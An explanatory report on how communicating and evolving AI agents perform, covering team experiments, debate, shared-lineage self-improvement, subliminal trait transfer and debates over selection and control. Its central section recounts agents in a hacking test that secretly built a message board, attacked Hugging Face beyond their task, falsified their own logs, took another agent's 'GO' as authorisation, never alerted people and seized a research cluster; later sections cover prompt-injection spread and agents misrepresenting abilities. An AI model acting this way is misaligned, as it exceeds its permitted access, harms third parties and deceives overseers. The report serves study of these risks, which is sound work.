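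Even if the proof is correct, the run does not show how much the agents gained from sharing. OpenAI did not report a comparison with 10,000 agents that couldn't communicate. Its staff also redirected the agents during the run, chose which solution to give them and replaced the model with a better-trained version. Even the first model was significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI started the effort after hearing a rumour about work by two mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster. The company says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw this work before its release. It also says that data from the pair's use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it can't rule this out.

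### Teams against separate agents

Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, ran the comparison that the Navier–Stokes run lacks. They gave identical agents the same task and resources, and let some of them communicate through shared files. No agent was in charge. Each agent in a team had to claim a different approach and report its findings with evidence. It could adopt another agent's approach only if that approach was clearly better, and even then it had to keep one variation of its own.

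One test used ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar grid games in which the player must work out the rules, the goal and the controls. Each game has six to ten levels, and what a player learns on one level helps on the next. In another test, agents wrote programs to pack irregular pieces into the smallest possible rectangle. In a third, they tried to make the smallest program that could recognise handwritten digits with at least 99.4% accuracy.

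| Task | Separate agents | Communicating team |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 games solved, three agents | 1.4% | 4.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3 games solved, five agents | 2.2% | 8.0% |
| Best packing score within three hours | 0.883 | 0.945 |
| Best packing score within 72 hours, with a stronger model | 0.893 | 0.922 |
| Smallest digit recogniser, four agents | 3,160 bytes | 1,957 bytes |

On ARC-AGI-3, a team of five did as well as 33 separate agents. In one game, 64 single attempts all failed, while teams of five succeeded 65% of the time. This is expected when a problem has several steps and agents can share each success. But teams of five completed only four of the 25 games, and in seven games they made less progress on average than the best of five separate agents.

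The teams also wrote almost twice as many tokens as the same number of separate agents, but the extra writing does not explain the gain. Matching a team's results with more separate agents would have taken about four to five times as many tokens as the team used. In two of the games, Park and colleagues gave a single agent five times the usual number of moves, and it still did worse than the team.

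In the packing task, the agents built on one another's work. One agent proposed placing each piece where it would touch as many others as possible, but its version was too slow to help much. A second agent rebuilt the method from the first one's message, without reading its code, and made it fast enough to search more thoroughly. A third then counted contact with the walls of the rectangle as well. The result beat the previous record of 0.894, although this compares the best runs of each kind, not averages.

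In the digit task, one agent's design had fallen behind the team's best. The agent combined part of its own design with another agent's improvements, and the team soon reached its final record of 1,957 bytes, compared with 2,461 for the best known human solution.

Communication did not help when agents had little time or could not measure their progress. The separate agents were ahead for about the first hour of the digit task. In the two games, a team whose members each had a fifth of the usual moves did worse than a single agent with the full allowance. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, pairs of communicating agents did no better than two separate attempts. The feedback in these tasks may not show which of two unfinished solutions is better.

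### Debates and votes

Many earlier studies tested debate, in which several agents answer a question, read each other's answers and answer again. Debate often beats a single answer, but so does asking the same model several times and taking the most common answer. A fair test has to compare debate with this vote.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reviewed nine studies with this problem in mind. In one of them, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average, a debate between five agents 71.5%, and a vote among five separate answers 74.7%. The agents would have scored 3.2 points higher by voting without debating, so communication doesn't explain the debate's 4.5-point gain over a single answer. Across the eight studies that reported comparisons with votes or with equal resources, communicating systems scored 4.2 points lower on average. The ninth study, which compared systems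 at roughly similar cost, found a gain of two points. Six of the nine studies set out to test claims about multi-agent systems sceptically, so their average may not represent the field.

Giving one agent more time to think is another alternative to communication. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared single agents with groups on questions that require combining several facts. Given the same number of thinking tokens, single agents consistently matched or beat groups across three families of models. The paper's theoretical explanation is that a single agent can see all its earlier reasoning, while agents in a group see only what the others put in their messages, which may leave out something important.

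A simple model from Sajjadi Mohammadabadi partly explains why communication helps in some studies and hurts in others. Suppose that in each round of debate, a fraction *a* of the agents with wrong answers switch to the right one, and a fraction *b* of those with right answers switch to a wrong one. Accuracy then moves towards *a*/(*a* + *b*), wherever it starts. If *a* is 20% and *b* is 10%, accuracy moves towards 67%, so a group that starts at 50% improves and one that starts at 80% gets worse.

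If agents can test an answer before they adopt it, they will rarely give up a right answer for a wrong one, so *b* is close to zero and accuracy moves towards 100%. The agents in the packing task had a program to score their solutions, while agents debating a general knowledge question usually have only each other's opinions.

### Premature agreement and copied errors

Agents that read each other's answers can quickly agree on a wrong one. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi had five copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, debate 250 difficult exam questions for three rounds. The copies were unanimous and wrong on 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% when they answered separately. Agreement among agents that have talked to each other is therefore much weaker evidence that they are right than agreement among agents that haven't.

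Another experiment tested whether agents can pool what they know. Five agents all saw the same four clues, which favoured a wrong answer. Each also saw two of another six clues, which favoured the right one. A single agent with all the clues was right 92.5% of the time. The five agents with divided clues were right only 18.2% of the time after a debate, less than the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. All five agents shared all their own clues in only 6% of cases.

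The pressure to conform was strong. When an agent's four partners all named the wrong answer, it moved away from that answer only 4.4% of the time, compared with 63% when it received irrelevant messages from other problems instead. Llama 3.1 8B is far weaker than the leading models of 2026, so these figures may overstate the problem for newer agents. Still, they show that dividing information among agents can do harm when one agent could have read all of it.

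Copying is less dangerous if agents keep some independence. Park and colleagues' rules helped with this by requiring agents to start with different approaches and keep a variation after adopting someone else's. OpenAI's groups worked apart before receiving each other's insights, much like the partly connected groups of students in Derex and Boyd's remedy game. Neither Park's team nor OpenAI reported a version without this separation, so it isn't clear how much the separation contributed.

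### The cost of messages

The number of tokens used to write and read messages rises quickly as a group grows. If every agent reads every other agent's messages, five agents have 20 sender–receiver pairs and ten have 90. The three-round debates between five copies of Llama used as many tokens as about 22 separate answers. By Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's formula, ten agents would use as many as about 63 separate answers, nearly three times as many tokens as five agents.

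Ten thousand agents can't all read each other's messages. If each of the 2.7 million messages in the Navier–Stokes run contained 100 tokens, an agent would have to read 270 million tokens to see them all. That is about 20 times what the average agent would have written if 10,000 agents had worked throughout. Large groups therefore need some way to decide what is worth passing on. In OpenAI's run, Codex and the staff who directed it partly did this.

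Longer messages are not always better. *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* (2026) found that the extra text could supply useful context or add overhead, depending on the receiving agent's task. In one test with 72 steps, doubling the maximum message length cut the share of messages that exceeded it from 89% to 28%, but accuracy rose only from 81.9% to 83.3%, or one more correct step.

### Many copies of one model

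Copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so a large group may contain much less variety than its size suggests. Statisticians describe this with an effective number of independent opinions. For *K* agents whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, it is

*K*ₑ = *K* / (1 + (*K* − 1)ρ).

If the correlation is 0.1, ten agents are worth about five independent ones, and 10,000 agents are worth only about ten. The formula applies when a group averages or votes. In a search, though, one agent with an unusual idea can succeed for everyone if a test confirms that the idea works.

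Mixing models can reduce the correlation between their answers without making the group more accurate. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi combined Llama with Qwen, a model from another company, their answers were less strongly correlated, but voting did not become more accurate. A more varied group can still give worse answers if the added model is weaker.

### Sharing improvements between lineages

In most of these experiments, agents improve a solution but stay the same themselves. The Darwin Gödel Machine improves the agents, but its lineages are isolated, so a useful tool that appears in one lineage has to arise again in another. *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) removes this isolation. Its system picks two parent agents at a time and gives each the other's record of code changes, attempted tasks and failures. Each parent then uses both records to write an improved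 version of itself.

Weng and colleagues compared this system with their own version of the Darwin Gödel Machine. Both systems produced the same number of agents and used the same schedule of language models, and each run on SWE-bench cost about $13,000.

| Measure | Isolated lineages | Shared experience |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified | 56.7% | 71.0% |
| Score on Polyglot | 68.3% | 88.3% |
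| Useful tools in the best agent, out of nine | 5 | 8 |
| Earlier agents that contributed to the best one | 9 | 17 |
| Rounds needed to repair a deliberately added bug | 5.0 | 1.4 |

Other agents in the isolated system discovered the four tools that its best agent lacked, but those tools stayed in their own lineages. This resembles clonal interference in bacteria, where a useful mutation is lost because a fitter lineage outcompetes the one carrying it. Sharing let the best agent collect tools from several lineages, much as organisms can combine mutations through recombination or horizontal gene transfer.

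This is the most direct evidence that communication speeds up machine evolution, but the sharing system also used a different rule for choosing parents, which favoured agents that solved an unusual set of tasks and may account for part of the gain. The researchers also did not compare the system with giving an agent more attempts. *Dalek* (2026) cites a study in which automatically evolving the code around a model did not consistently beat extra attempts when both had the same computation and feedback.

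The *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) lets an agent change its code after comparing its attempt at a task with one by an agent from another lineage. *MetaShare* (2026) keeps a shared record of which kinds of change worked and which failed. Sharing failures could be especially useful, because most proposed changes bring no improvement and other lineages would otherwise repeat the same failed changes.

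### Training a model on its own teamwork

In *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026) made the benefits of communication permanent by training a model on records of its own teamwork. Copies of one model, Qwen3.6-27B, work as a team, with one copy assigning tasks to the others. The same model judges the results and rewrites the instructions for who does what and what they report. After several rounds, the researchers train the model on the best records, then repeat the process with the improved model. This is Lamarckian inheritance within a single lineage, whereas Weng and colleagues' system shares experience between lineages.

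After two cycles, outside models rated the trained model's work above the original's in 69.9% of judgements on three research tasks, up from 53.9% after one cycle. The trained model also scored higher on four public tests of research work, though only very slightly on one. The gains did not extend to Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests a different kind of task. The model's score there fell from 37.3% to 35.2%, a difference within the normal variation between runs.

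After two cycles, the trained model delegated part of its work without being told to in 87 of 110 attempts, compared with one of 110 for the original. Training on records of teamwork also worked better than training on records of one agent working alone. A model trained on teamwork beat the original in 68.3% of judgements, compared with 64.0% for one trained on about 1.4 times as much single-agent text. This may be partly because the teams' work was better to begin with. Lee and colleagues completed only two cycles, too few to show whether the improvement would continue or speed up.

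### Conventions and culture among agents

When many agents interact repeatedly, they can develop shared habits that nobody designed. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, repeatedly paired language-model agents, asked each to choose a name from a list, and rewarded the pair if their choices matched. Each agent remembered only its own recent encounters, yet whole populations settled on one name.

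Some names won more often than others even when individual agents had shown no preference at the start, so testing one agent may not reveal how a population will behave. A large enough minority that always used a different name could also convert the rest. The names were all equally good, so the experiment shows that agents can coordinate, not that they improve.

Culture can also change over generations of agents. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had agents repeatedly decide how much to give to others in a game where generosity benefits the group. The most successful agents survived to the next generation, and new agents saw the survivors' strategies before forming their own. Under the same selection and copying rules, groups based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative and groups based on GPT-4o did not, so the outcome depended on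 the model.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, shows how agents communicate outside the laboratory. In *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, Holtz (2026) analysed the network's first few days and found that more than nine in ten comments received no reply and about a third of all messages were exact copies of others. Conversations this short give agents little chance to correct or develop an idea. The agents' behaviour may have changed as the network grew. People could also tell their agents what to post, so these messages may not show what agents would do by themselves.

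## How has communication between AI systems led to harm?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to leave one another messages, and about 700 of them then attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Unwanted behaviour can also spread through training data. In experiments, models have picked up other models' traits from data that seemed unrelated to those traits.

### The Hugging Face incident

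The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each task gives an agent a program with a known security flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a secret piece of text called a flag. Some tasks are impossible because the flaw gives no access to the flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. During the incident, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

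The agents were supposed to work alone and without the internet, but they all installed software from the same internal store. In May, during training, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in the store asking other agents for it. Other agents found such notes and began to leave their own. In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the store after heavy use crashed it, and the rebuild erased the messages. The managers handling the response did not realise how significant the communication was.

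On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found a new way to post a request for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), produced with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

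On 10 July, one agent found Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the internet and shared them. The next day, agents broke into the company's servers. They eventually downloaded four private collections of code and a limited amount of other internal data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams had seen an agent using the earlier message board. OpenAI's technical report calls the incident the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation.

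### What the messages contributed

The board let agents continue work that others had started. The agent that set up the board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger computing budget. The newcomer then sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with the newcomer.

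Discoveries also spread quickly. When one agent found a way to extract data from a Hugging Face server, a second agent reproduced the method and posted it, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to join the attack. They divided the work into specialised jobs, which a few agents assigned.

Some experiments would have been useless to an agent working alone. An agent's run ends when it submits its answer, so it cannot observe the program that scores it. Several agents left behind small programs that would report to the board when scoring began. Another agent volunteered for an experiment that risked permanently breaking its own test environment, then fell silent. Within about ten minutes, the other agents had concluded that the damage was permanent and were warning one another not to repeat the experiment.

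The agents also spread a false belief through the board. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, notes that within four hours they had a cheat that let them work out the flag for any task. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version made no such check, so they could have submitted their flags and received perfect scores. Agents passed the belief on to newcomers and spent days trying to get past a check that did not exist. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort and did not improve their scores.

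METR concluded that the group reached milestones a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. But nobody has run the same test without the board, and METR found it hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. Agents sometimes overwrote one another's work or ignored requests to wait. In one case, an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan, heard nothing and went ahead.

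### Why the agents joined

The models write out their reasoning before they act, which gives some evidence of their motives. METR had an AI model label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. Most of the agents gave more than one reason.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
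| Shared computing resources or login credentials | 66 |
| General exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to hack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The same AI model labelled understanding the scorer as the main motive for about 60% of the agents and finding solutions for about 30%, though METR did not have time to check the labels closely. OpenAI puts more weight on solutions, calling the search for them a primary driver of the incident. Both accounts could be true, because an agent could use a record of someone else's attempt for either purpose.

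Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One continued anyway because its task was impossible and, in its words, there were "peers doing it". A few refused to take part. Only three to six of the roughly 1,300 records that METR examined showed an agent considering whether to alert a person, and no agent did so.

These findings depend on evidence that METR could not fully check. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with records that often ran to millions of tokens each. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. METR found that the model made errors and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. Some agents had also tampered with their own records. At least 7% contained falsified actions, though the ones METR found were all small, obvious tests.

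Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI also limited the period under investigation. Nearly all of METR's evidence comes from 7 to 13 July, so it leaves out the following week, when agents gained control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters, and most of the earlier communication during training. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

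### How instructions spread through messages

A language model receives its owner's instructions, the documents it reads and other agents' messages as one long text. It has learned to treat these differently, but not reliably, so it may obey a command contained in a document or message. This weakness is known as prompt injection. If the command includes an instruction to send it to other agents, each agent that obeys can spread it further.

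Suppose ten agents read each message, and 5% of them obey its instruction and repeat it. Each message then leads to an average of 0.5 new messages, and the instruction soon stops spreading. If 20% do, each message leads to an average of two new ones, so the number of new messages doubles each round. A shared board makes spreading easier, because the original message stays where newcomers can find it. If 1,200 agents read it and 5% obey, it affects 60 agents even if none repeats it.

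According to the Hugging Face records, one agent paused because its instructions did not allow it to harm real systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and carried on. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate with other agents on some tasks, which may have made them too willing to accept such messages. The company paused some of its training after the incident and says it is now teaching models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

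METR found that participation in the attack rose from about 20% of the agents on the board to over 90% after one agent showed that it could read files on a Hugging Face server. A tool for falsifying records spread to only about 7% of the agents in the data, though METR thinks it missed some cases of this. The gap suggests that agents did not simply adopt everything they read. But the attack was also the board's main activity by then, while the tool was new, risky and useful mainly to agents that had not already seen their flag.

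Direct orders seem to explain only a minority of the participation, since an assignment or division of labour was among the reasons for 25 of the 100 agents. Most seem to have joined because they read on the board what was possible and what the other agents were doing. Nobody had planted a malicious instruction, so the incident does not show how far a deliberately designed one would spread.

The chain of communication can also include people. One agent gained access to an email account and considered using it to ask the owner of a private dataset for access. It asked the board first, and another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get past security). Other agents submitted malicious changes to Hugging Face under harmless descriptions. A person who believed such a description could have let the change through, even though the software was working as intended.

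### What the agents passed on

No agent's weights changed during the attack. The agents spread discoveries, assignments and ways of organising the board through text. This was mostly coordination and contagion, but there were signs of cultural evolution. Two agents seem to have invented personal mailboxes independently. No agent used the first, but others slowly adopted the second. Several hours later, one agent set up a mailbox and another copied the idea seven minutes later. The copier's mailbox eventually held 124 entries. After 13 July, a new wave of agents found the board and adopted earlier agents' method of signing messages.

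Conventions on the board therefore varied, passed from agent to agent, and some spread more widely than others. METR did not measure whether agents that used a convention did better than those that didn't, so the most widely copied conventions may not have been the most useful.

The agents' tendency to set up a message board probably began in training. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that agents had occasionally used improvised channels to share information. Training then reinforced this behaviour. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant during the run, but more serious forms, such as sharing data with other agents, became much more common. OpenAI thinks the habit began as a side effect of training models to work together through an official tool.

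Every agent that ran on the finished model started with whatever tendency its weights contained. Deleting the messages did not remove the agents' inclination to write more, which may explain why they had a new board within about two days after OpenAI erased the old one. In this report's terms, the tendency was an acquired trait that passed to copies by Lamarckian inheritance. The reward used in training had selected for it, so this was a breeder scenario in which the breeder selected for a trait by accident.

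The agents did not reproduce, however. OpenAI started every one of them, and success on the board did not lead to more copies. OpenAI also ended the lineage by shutting down the research model and the models derived from it. METR did not investigate whether the model might otherwise have influenced OpenAI's products indirectly, for example by generating training data for them.

### Subliminal learning

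Training data can pass a trait from one model to another without mentioning it. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In an example from *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), researchers tell a teacher model to be obsessed with cats, then ask it to continue sequences of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982". A student model trained on the resulting numbers is more likely to choose cats when asked for its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues removed the 23% to 38% of outputs that broke the required number format and trained each student on 10,000 of the rest.

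The effect usually depends on the teacher and the student starting from the same model. If making the teacher fond of cats raises a weight that also slightly affects its choice of numbers, then training the student to imitate those numbers will tend to raise the same weight. In a different model, that weight would have a different function.

This can be shown for a small training step. Let *d* be the change in the teacher's weights, and let *J* be a table of how much each weight affects each output on the number task. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *Jd*. One gradient step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by

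*s* = η*J*ᵀ*Jd*,

where η sets the size of the step. Multiplying the two changes weight by weight and adding up the results gives

*d* · *s* = η|*Jd*|²,

which can never be negative. The student therefore cannot move in the opposite direction to the teacher, whatever the data is about. Cloud and colleagues proved a similar result. It does not say how far the student moves, and in experiments that varies a great deal.

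Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, tested whether a trait could be passed down through many generations of models. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 90 question-and-answer pairs in which every answer named the owl. Each of these teacher models wrote 30,000 number sequences, and a filter kept only those made of digits and punctuation. The researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining sequences, had it write sequences to train the next copy, and repeated this for ten generations. They then asked each model 20 questions about choosing an animal, three times each.

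| Model | Answers that mentioned owls |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0% |
| Teachers | 100% |
| First generation | 55.6% |
| Tenth generation | 21.1% |

After the first generation, the rate fell by an average of about 10% per generation. These figures come from only three lineages, and Vo and colleagues chose two of them because their teachers produced a lot of usable data. Among eight teachers trained in the same way, the share of outputs that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. In another lineage, the teacher answered mostly in words, so too little data passed the filter and the trait disappeared.

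A model can also inherit a trait without showing it in its answers. When Vo and colleagues removed the instructions that normally precede a conversation with Qwen, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, but their internal calculations still leaned in the same direction as the teachers' on every question. The researchers then took the internal difference between one of these models and the original model and added it to the original's calculations. This made the original mention owls, even without the usual instructions. Testing only a model's answers could therefore miss an inherited trait.

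Other experiments have extended the effect, with mixed results:

- *Beyond Owls* (2026) passed on an ability. A teacher trained to count letters in lists of words answered unrelated questions, and a student that trained on those answers improved at counting letters from 27.3% to 59.8%. The teacher scored 95.2%. The student could already do the task badly, so the training strengthened a skill it had.
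- *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) used ordinary sentences instead of numbers. Two of five traits passed on strongly, two weakly and one not at all.
- *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student may take on a related trait instead of the teacher's own, which a test for the original trait would miss.
- *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the animal result in Qwen2.5-7B, with some differences in the numbers.

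A trait may not always need a shared starting model to pass from one model to another. Vo and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which ordinary language carried a trait between models with different designs. Numbers may fail to do this because different models represent them differently.

The effect may also depend on how the student trains. Many of these experiments use LoRA, a method that takes less computation because it trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* argues that the effect is a by-product of this method, because it disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. Another team also found the effect reliably only with methods of this kind, but thinks this reveals how the effect works and doesn't make it less real. LoRA is widely used, so the effect could matter in practice.

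Subliminal learning is a form of inheritance, since a trait passes from one generation of models to the next. But these experiments did not include selection, because each model trained one successor regardless of how it behaved. Without selection to maintain it, the owl trait gradually faded. It might have persisted or grown if developers had tested many successors and kept those that scored well on a task the trait happened to help with.

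Most of the traits in these experiments are harmless, and it is still uncertain how easily dangerous ones would spread through ordinary language. But if a developer trained a new model on text from a model with a hidden tendency to cheat, the new model might learn to cheat too, even if every mention of cheating had been removed from the text.

### Computer worms

Computer worms have spread from machine to machine since the 1980s without becoming much more capable by themselves. Boudry, replying to a reader of his blog, calls them a natural experiment in self-spreading software. Billions of machines have been exposed to them, and some worms change their code with every copy. Yet they have not taken over the internet, because security companies keep adapting to them. He describes this as a permanent arms race that neither side wins.

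Computer worms have heredity, because their copies carry the same code, and selection, because those that escape detection leave more copies. But they lack a good source of variation. Their new abilities generally come from human programmers, as with the viruses that Farmer and Belin described. Worms that alter their own code mostly change its appearance to avoid recognition, and still do the same job. Worms therefore do not show open-ended evolution, in which a lineage keeps producing new abilities without outside help.

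The agents in the Hugging Face incident had the opposite limitation. Within a few days they had invented a series of increasingly sophisticated tools, but they depended on OpenAI to start new agents and provide computing power. When a large share of them stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not determine, the attack lost all its main coordinators and began to wind down.

The history of worms is therefore weak evidence about software that can both copy itself and write its own improvements. Boudry's point about defenders applies more directly. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, and OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its staff more than a day before the break-in.

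## Would fast-evolving AI become dangerous, and can people stay in control?

The main danger is that AI systems could one day copy themselves and compete for computing power without anyone deciding which versions survive. Researchers on both sides of the debate agree this would be dangerous, but they disagree about how close it is and whether competition between companies could make AI harmful even while people control the copying.

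### Competition, selfishness and speed

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety makes the best-known version of the argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argues that competition selects among AI systems, that selection favours selfish ones, and that the process could be too fast for people to correct. He calls a system selfish if its behaviour helps it spread at the expense of others, whether or not it intends this.

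The claim about competition depends on AI meeting the three conditions for evolution. AI systems vary because customers adapt them to different jobs. Developers reuse code, data and methods, so even a model trained from scratch inherits much from earlier ones. People copy the systems that do well and abandon the rest. Hendrycks expects this competition to weaken human control, because a company that checks everything its AI does will have higher costs than a rival that trusts its AI.

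To show why selfish systems would win, Hendrycks imagines a company that tells its agent never to break the law and a rival that only tells its agent not to get caught. The rival's agent has more options, so it will tend to do better, and other companies will copy it. An AI would also spread more easily if it merely appeared useful, made itself hard to switch off, or gained money and influence.

Hendrycks doubts that evolution would make AI systems kind to people, though it sometimes produces kindness. Animals help those who can return the favour, but an AI far more capable than people would have little to gain from them. Animals also help relatives, who share their genes, but AI systems would be more closely related to one another than to us. He also doesn't want to rely on intelligent systems becoming moral, because they would have to discover moral truths, those truths would have to be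 good for people, and the systems would have to act on them.

Hendrycks argues that the number of generations matters more than the time they take, and that millions or billions of AI generations could pass in a human lifetime. A million generations in 80 years means one every 42 minutes, and a billion means one every two and a half seconds. An agent can rewrite a prompt that quickly, but the Darwin Gödel Machine took about eight hours to produce and test each new agent. A company that finished a new model every six weeks would produce only about 700 in 80 years. Selection also can't act until some variants have done better than others. If dishonest sales agents outsell honest ones, the difference may take months of sales to appear, however fast the agents can copy themselves.

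The step from selection to selfishness is weaker still, because whether selection favours selfishness depends on who does the selecting. The lawbreaking agent wins only if its customers, its developers and the courts don't notice what it does or don't mind.

### Domestication

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI can meet the three conditions for evolution, but those conditions don't specify what does the selecting. Lions that kill their rivals' cubs leave more descendants, while a dog that bites people may leave none because its owner won't breed from it. Selection favors aggression in the first case and works against it in the second. Their main objection is that Hendrycks starts with a definition broad enough to include breeding, then draws a conclusion that holds only for blind selection, where nobody chooses the traits.

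By their test, a population is domesticated as long as people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. AI systems are still fully domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop, approve and release. Developers also try to remove signs of selfishness and deceit, which puts systems with those traits at a disadvantage. But a domesticated population can still be dangerous. People have bred vicious dogs, and an army could select AI systems for their ability to kill.

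Competition can even make a technology safer. Flying became much safer while airlines competed, because passengers avoid airlines that crash, regulators set standards and courts award damages. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed serious security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements helped bankrupt it. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, since it has far more uses and engineers understand it less well. But they point out that people bred animals and plants successfully for millennia without knowing about genes.

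The comparison with airlines works best where failures are obvious, because customers can only select against faults they can detect. Everyone hears about a plane crash, but a wrong answer from an AI may go unnoticed for years.

Boudry and Friederich also argue that when companies and systems borrow improvements from one another, lineages mix and natural selection has less effect. If rivals can copy a useful trick within a day, the system that invented it gains little advantage and leaves few extra successors. Communication could therefore speed up adaptation while weakening selection among whole lineages. That is only partly reassuring, because harmful tricks can spread the same way. A method of avoiding detection could pass between many lineages without any of them outcompeting the rest.

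### A market that favoured wrong answers

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, October 2026) tested what selection does to AI agents. Populations of 20 agents earned imaginary money by solving arithmetic problems such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936). All the agents used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their prompts.

Each agent began with 1,000 units of money and received 100 for every answer, right or wrong. In one market it paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer, so it had to get at least 80% right to avoid losing money. In the other market there was no fine, but the agent paid one unit for every token it wrote, so it lost money if it used more than 100 tokens per answer. When an agent went bankrupt, the program replaced it with a new one, whose prompt was rewritten from that of one of the five most profitable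 survivors.

For comparison, a third version had no payments and removed two agents at random in each round. The researchers ran each version ten times, with 25 rounds per run.

| | First round | Fines for wrong answers | Charges for tokens | No selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 37–38% | 94% | 10% | 67% |
| Tokens per answer | 309–312 | 443 | 160 | 383 |

In the market that charged for tokens, accuracy collapsed even though nothing rewarded wrong answers. Claude gets more sums right when it writes out its working, so selecting for short answers also selected for wrong ones. Biologists call these correlated traits. By the end, prompts in this market contained instructions such as "Silence is mandatory", while prompts in the other market told agents to double-check their calculations. In eight of the ten runs with token charges, every surviving agent descended from a single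 founder.

The agents couldn't have planned this, because they did not know the payment rules, received no feedback and had no memory of earlier rounds. Rewriting alone did not cause the collapse either. Without selection, accuracy rose, although the rise could be due to chance.

These results support part of Hendrycks's argument, since a harmful trait spread although the payment rules did not target it and no agent was pursuing it. That trait was giving wrong answers, which is very different from seeking power. The researchers chose sums knowing that accuracy depends on writing out the working, but in other cases such links may be harder to foresee. People also designed the market and controlled all the copying, so this was a breeder scenario. It shows that breeders who select for one trait can get another they don't want, which makes the comparison with domestication less reassuring. The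 agents never communicated, and the experiment used one model and one kind of task.

Pilgrim and colleagues cite another study that found behavior closer to the deception Hendrycks predicts. Agents that bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions began to misrepresent their abilities, and won more contracts by doing so. Each agent changed itself, so the deception did not come from selection between agents.

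### Could AI escape its breeders?

*Evolvable AI* accepts the distinction between breeding and uncontrolled evolution, but argues that people could lose control of the breeding. Müller and colleagues define evolvable AI as AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. They consider the ability to keep evolving towards greater complexity a more important threshold than human-level intelligence. This is plausible because viruses evolve and kill people without any intelligence.

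The philosopher Maarten Boudry quotes and answers the paper's objections to his work in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*. One objection is that farmers select for traits such as the taste of milk, which don't help a cow escape, while developers select for cognitive ability, which could help an AI escape. Boudry replies that chess programs now play far better than people and are no harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves, whereas an agent that writes software and uses the internet already has many of the skills it would need to get around restrictions, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

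Another objection is that anyone can download, change and share models with open weights. Even if the original developer selects for obedience, a social media company may select for holding people's attention, and criminals for skill at hacking. Boudry compares this to medieval farming, in which thousands of people bred crops without a central plan. He thinks having so many different aims makes it less likely that all AI will evolve the same bad traits. That is probably true, but one harmful lineage could be enough to cause a disaster.

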